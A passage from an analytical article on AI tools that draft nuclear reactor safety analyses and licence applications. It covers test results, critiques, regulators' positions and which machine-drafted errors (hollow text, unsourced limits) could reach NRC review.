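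They commented that sections regularly summarised the type of content a section should contain instead of giving the content, which is an exact description of hollow text. A sentence saying that the section describes how the plant meets its safety functions would fit any reactor, including one that does not meet them. One analyst wrote that the document "lacks quantitative nuclear design parameters". Some of those values did not exist yet because the reactor was hypothetical, and others were in tables and figures that the software could not read.

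The analysts nevertheless judged the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that starting from it would save about 50 per cent of the time needed to write the document by hand, though nobody timed either method. The chapter is mostly description, so the estimate may not apply to chapters on hazards and accidents, where analysis takes more of the effort.

The original plan was more demanding. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) had set it out under the same title as the case study.

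| What the team planned | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Compare the draft, section by section, with an approved analysis that people wrote | Made no comparison, because the approved analysis used an older template |
| Have independent experts score it on a checklist that included time to completion | Collected written comments and an estimate of the time saved |
| Check that repeated runs gave the same general content | Repeated one of the settings tests, and described the output as not reproducible |
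| Have Department staff review the result as if a developer had submitted it | Has not reported reaching this stage |

The main limitation is that the team had no approved version or list of known faults to compare the draft with, so it could count the errors that the analysts noticed but not the ones they missed. The software's feature for checking the whole document was also not working.

Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for a standard way of scoring generated nuclear documents, but they also describe the saving as "demonstrated" and "validated". The laboratory intends to use the tool next on LOTUS, a real test facility. The Department's announcement of the Everstar test mentions a study showing that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review by as much as 50 per cent, wording that closely matches a projection in the plan. Neither test measured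 how long regulatory review took.

### Whether the writing is where the understanding happens

Guerra and Khlaaf, in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that such tools are based on a misunderstanding of licensing, which is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. British regulators require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". The documents record what those people learned by examining hazards and comparing designs. A company that generated the documents without doing that work would meet the requirement on paper, but its staff would not gain the understanding that licensing is meant to ensure.

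They also argue that a model's text can look compliant while containing small errors about regulations, standards or dose limits, and that readers tend to trust a machine's output. Checking carefully enough to overcome that trust would, they think, probably take longer than writing the document unaided. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. That mistake is a good reason not to treat the Idaho analysts' estimate as a measurement.

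Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite GPT-4o and a version of Claude scoring below 50 per cent on a test of short factual questions, but the models answered from memory, which is a different task from searching project files. They also say that newer models are less accurate, but in the one section that the Idaho team compared, the newer models made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o.

Supporters reply that the tools don't replace the engineering. In the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft's AI to streamline nuclear licensing*, Idaho National Laboratory says the Microsoft software performs no analysis and only assembles documents, which people then verify. Engineers still calculate the temperatures and leak rates. The software would save a lot of work, since the NRC's review of one small reactor design, NuScale, took more than 250,000 staff hours. Harter says that less time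 on paperwork leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. The Department's spokesperson adds that Gordian can flag inconsistencies between source documents that people might miss even after several rounds of review.

This is a good answer for a document that restates finished work. In the Everstar test, experts had already written the preliminary analysis, so they had already gained whatever understanding comes from writing one. The answer is weaker for an original safety analysis, which the Department hopes to generate later, because the people who submit it might never have worked through the hazards. Assembling a document from existing work can also introduce new errors, as the containment leak limit showed.

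The Idaho report mentions that the project team were not nuclear safety specialists, and treats this as an advantage of the tool. Guerra and Khlaaf criticise a Microsoft proposal that also involves a user without expertise. In it, the user asks a model to explain an image from a plant's licence application, and they object that nobody who needed that explanation would be qualified to work on such an application. People who lack the training can produce a draft that mentions boric acid, and they would not know to remove the mention.

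### What the regulators have said

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Software that drafts a licence application would presumably belong with uses where a failure could be serious but people can check the output before anyone acts on it. For these, the regulators warn that "an unrevealed error could significantly impact safety" and call for a robust verification process. They also note that an AI system installed at several reactors could fail in the same way at all of them. A drafting tool that confuses limits with operating ranges could likewise repeat the mistake in every application it drafts. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

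The NRC's position appears in *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI). After examining its regulations and more than 500 guides, the NRC concluded in 2024 that its framework is "generally sufficient", though some areas may need clarification. It does not seem to have issued any rule specific to machine-written applications. An applicant therefore has to meet the same requirements however it produced the text, and may not have to disclose that a model drafted it.

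Two changes in 2026 indirectly affect machine-drafted safety documents. The first is an NRC rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has demonstrated. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes the agency as saying that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review". The second is guidance on the same route, which took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the draft guidance would let NRC staff adjust the depth of their review for features that another department had already examined. Applicants would still have to submit a complete application.

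The NRC is losing the reviewers most likely to notice that something is missing from a well-written chapter. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

NRC staff also use language models. In August 2025 the agency launched SimplifAI, a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that most of the agency's other AI uses are still pilots. In FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said she hopes AI will help reviewers find information faster and give newer employees access to "decades of institutional knowledge". Using the chatbot to look up a rule is fairly safe if the reviewer then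 reads the rule itself. A new employee who asks it what a chapter ought to contain might get an answer with the same gaps as the applicant's draft, particularly if the applicant also used an OpenAI model.

### Which errors would reach the regulator

The errors in these two tests differ in how easily a developer could catch them before submission.

| Error | What would catch it | How it could get through |
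|---|---|---|
| A leak limit that no source contains | A script that looks for the number in the cited file | The draft cites a whole document, or the source value is in a table that the software can't read |
| Boric acid control in a gas-cooled reactor | An engineer who knows the design | A genuine guide to other reactors supports the sentence |
| A safety limit given as part of the operating range | An engineer who opens the source and understands both terms | The number is in the right file |
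| No mention of the reactor protection system | An outline that requires the topic | The outline asks only for major structures |
| Text about what a section should contain | A reader who tries another reactor's name in it | The section mentions every required topic |

Gordian's rule of stating only what it can cite should prevent most errors of the first kind. The rule mainly addresses whether a source exists and contains the stated result, which are two of the five questions a reviewer can ask about a citation. It can't settle whether the result applies to the reactor under review or is enough to support the safety claim.

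The planned reviewing agent would help catch missing topics, since NRC guidance lists what an application must cover. But an agent given only the chapter and the guidance could approve a leak limit of 10,500, because the guidance does not contain this building's limit. To catch other errors, the agent would also need the design documents, and it would preferably use a different model from the one that wrote the chapter.

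The confidence grade could do harm if reviewers misread it. A grade of 98 per cent would mean that 2 of every 100 statements in Gordian's test documents were wrong. At that rate, a chapter with 2,080 statements would contain about 42 errors, and the grade would not help anyone find them. A reviewer who saw "98 per cent" on the cover might well open fewer sources. A mark beside each statement, showing whether someone had compared it with its source, would be more useful.

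The Department could test its tools quickly, because generating a chapter takes only a day. It could raise a calculated fuel temperature above its limit in a copy of the preliminary analysis, then check whether the chapter Gordian generates still concludes that the fuel is safe. It could also insert faults into a finished chapter and check whether the expert and the reviewing agent find them. Neither team has described running such tests.

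Without such figures, nobody can say how much each layer of review contributes, and the layers may soon change. Suppose a model drafts a preliminary analysis with ten hollow items, and the developer's engineers, the Department and the NRC each catch 60 per cent of the items that reach them. If their misses are independent, 0.64 of an item remains on average in the licensed design's documents. If the NRC catches none because it reviews only lightly the parts the Department has already examined, the average rises to 1.6.
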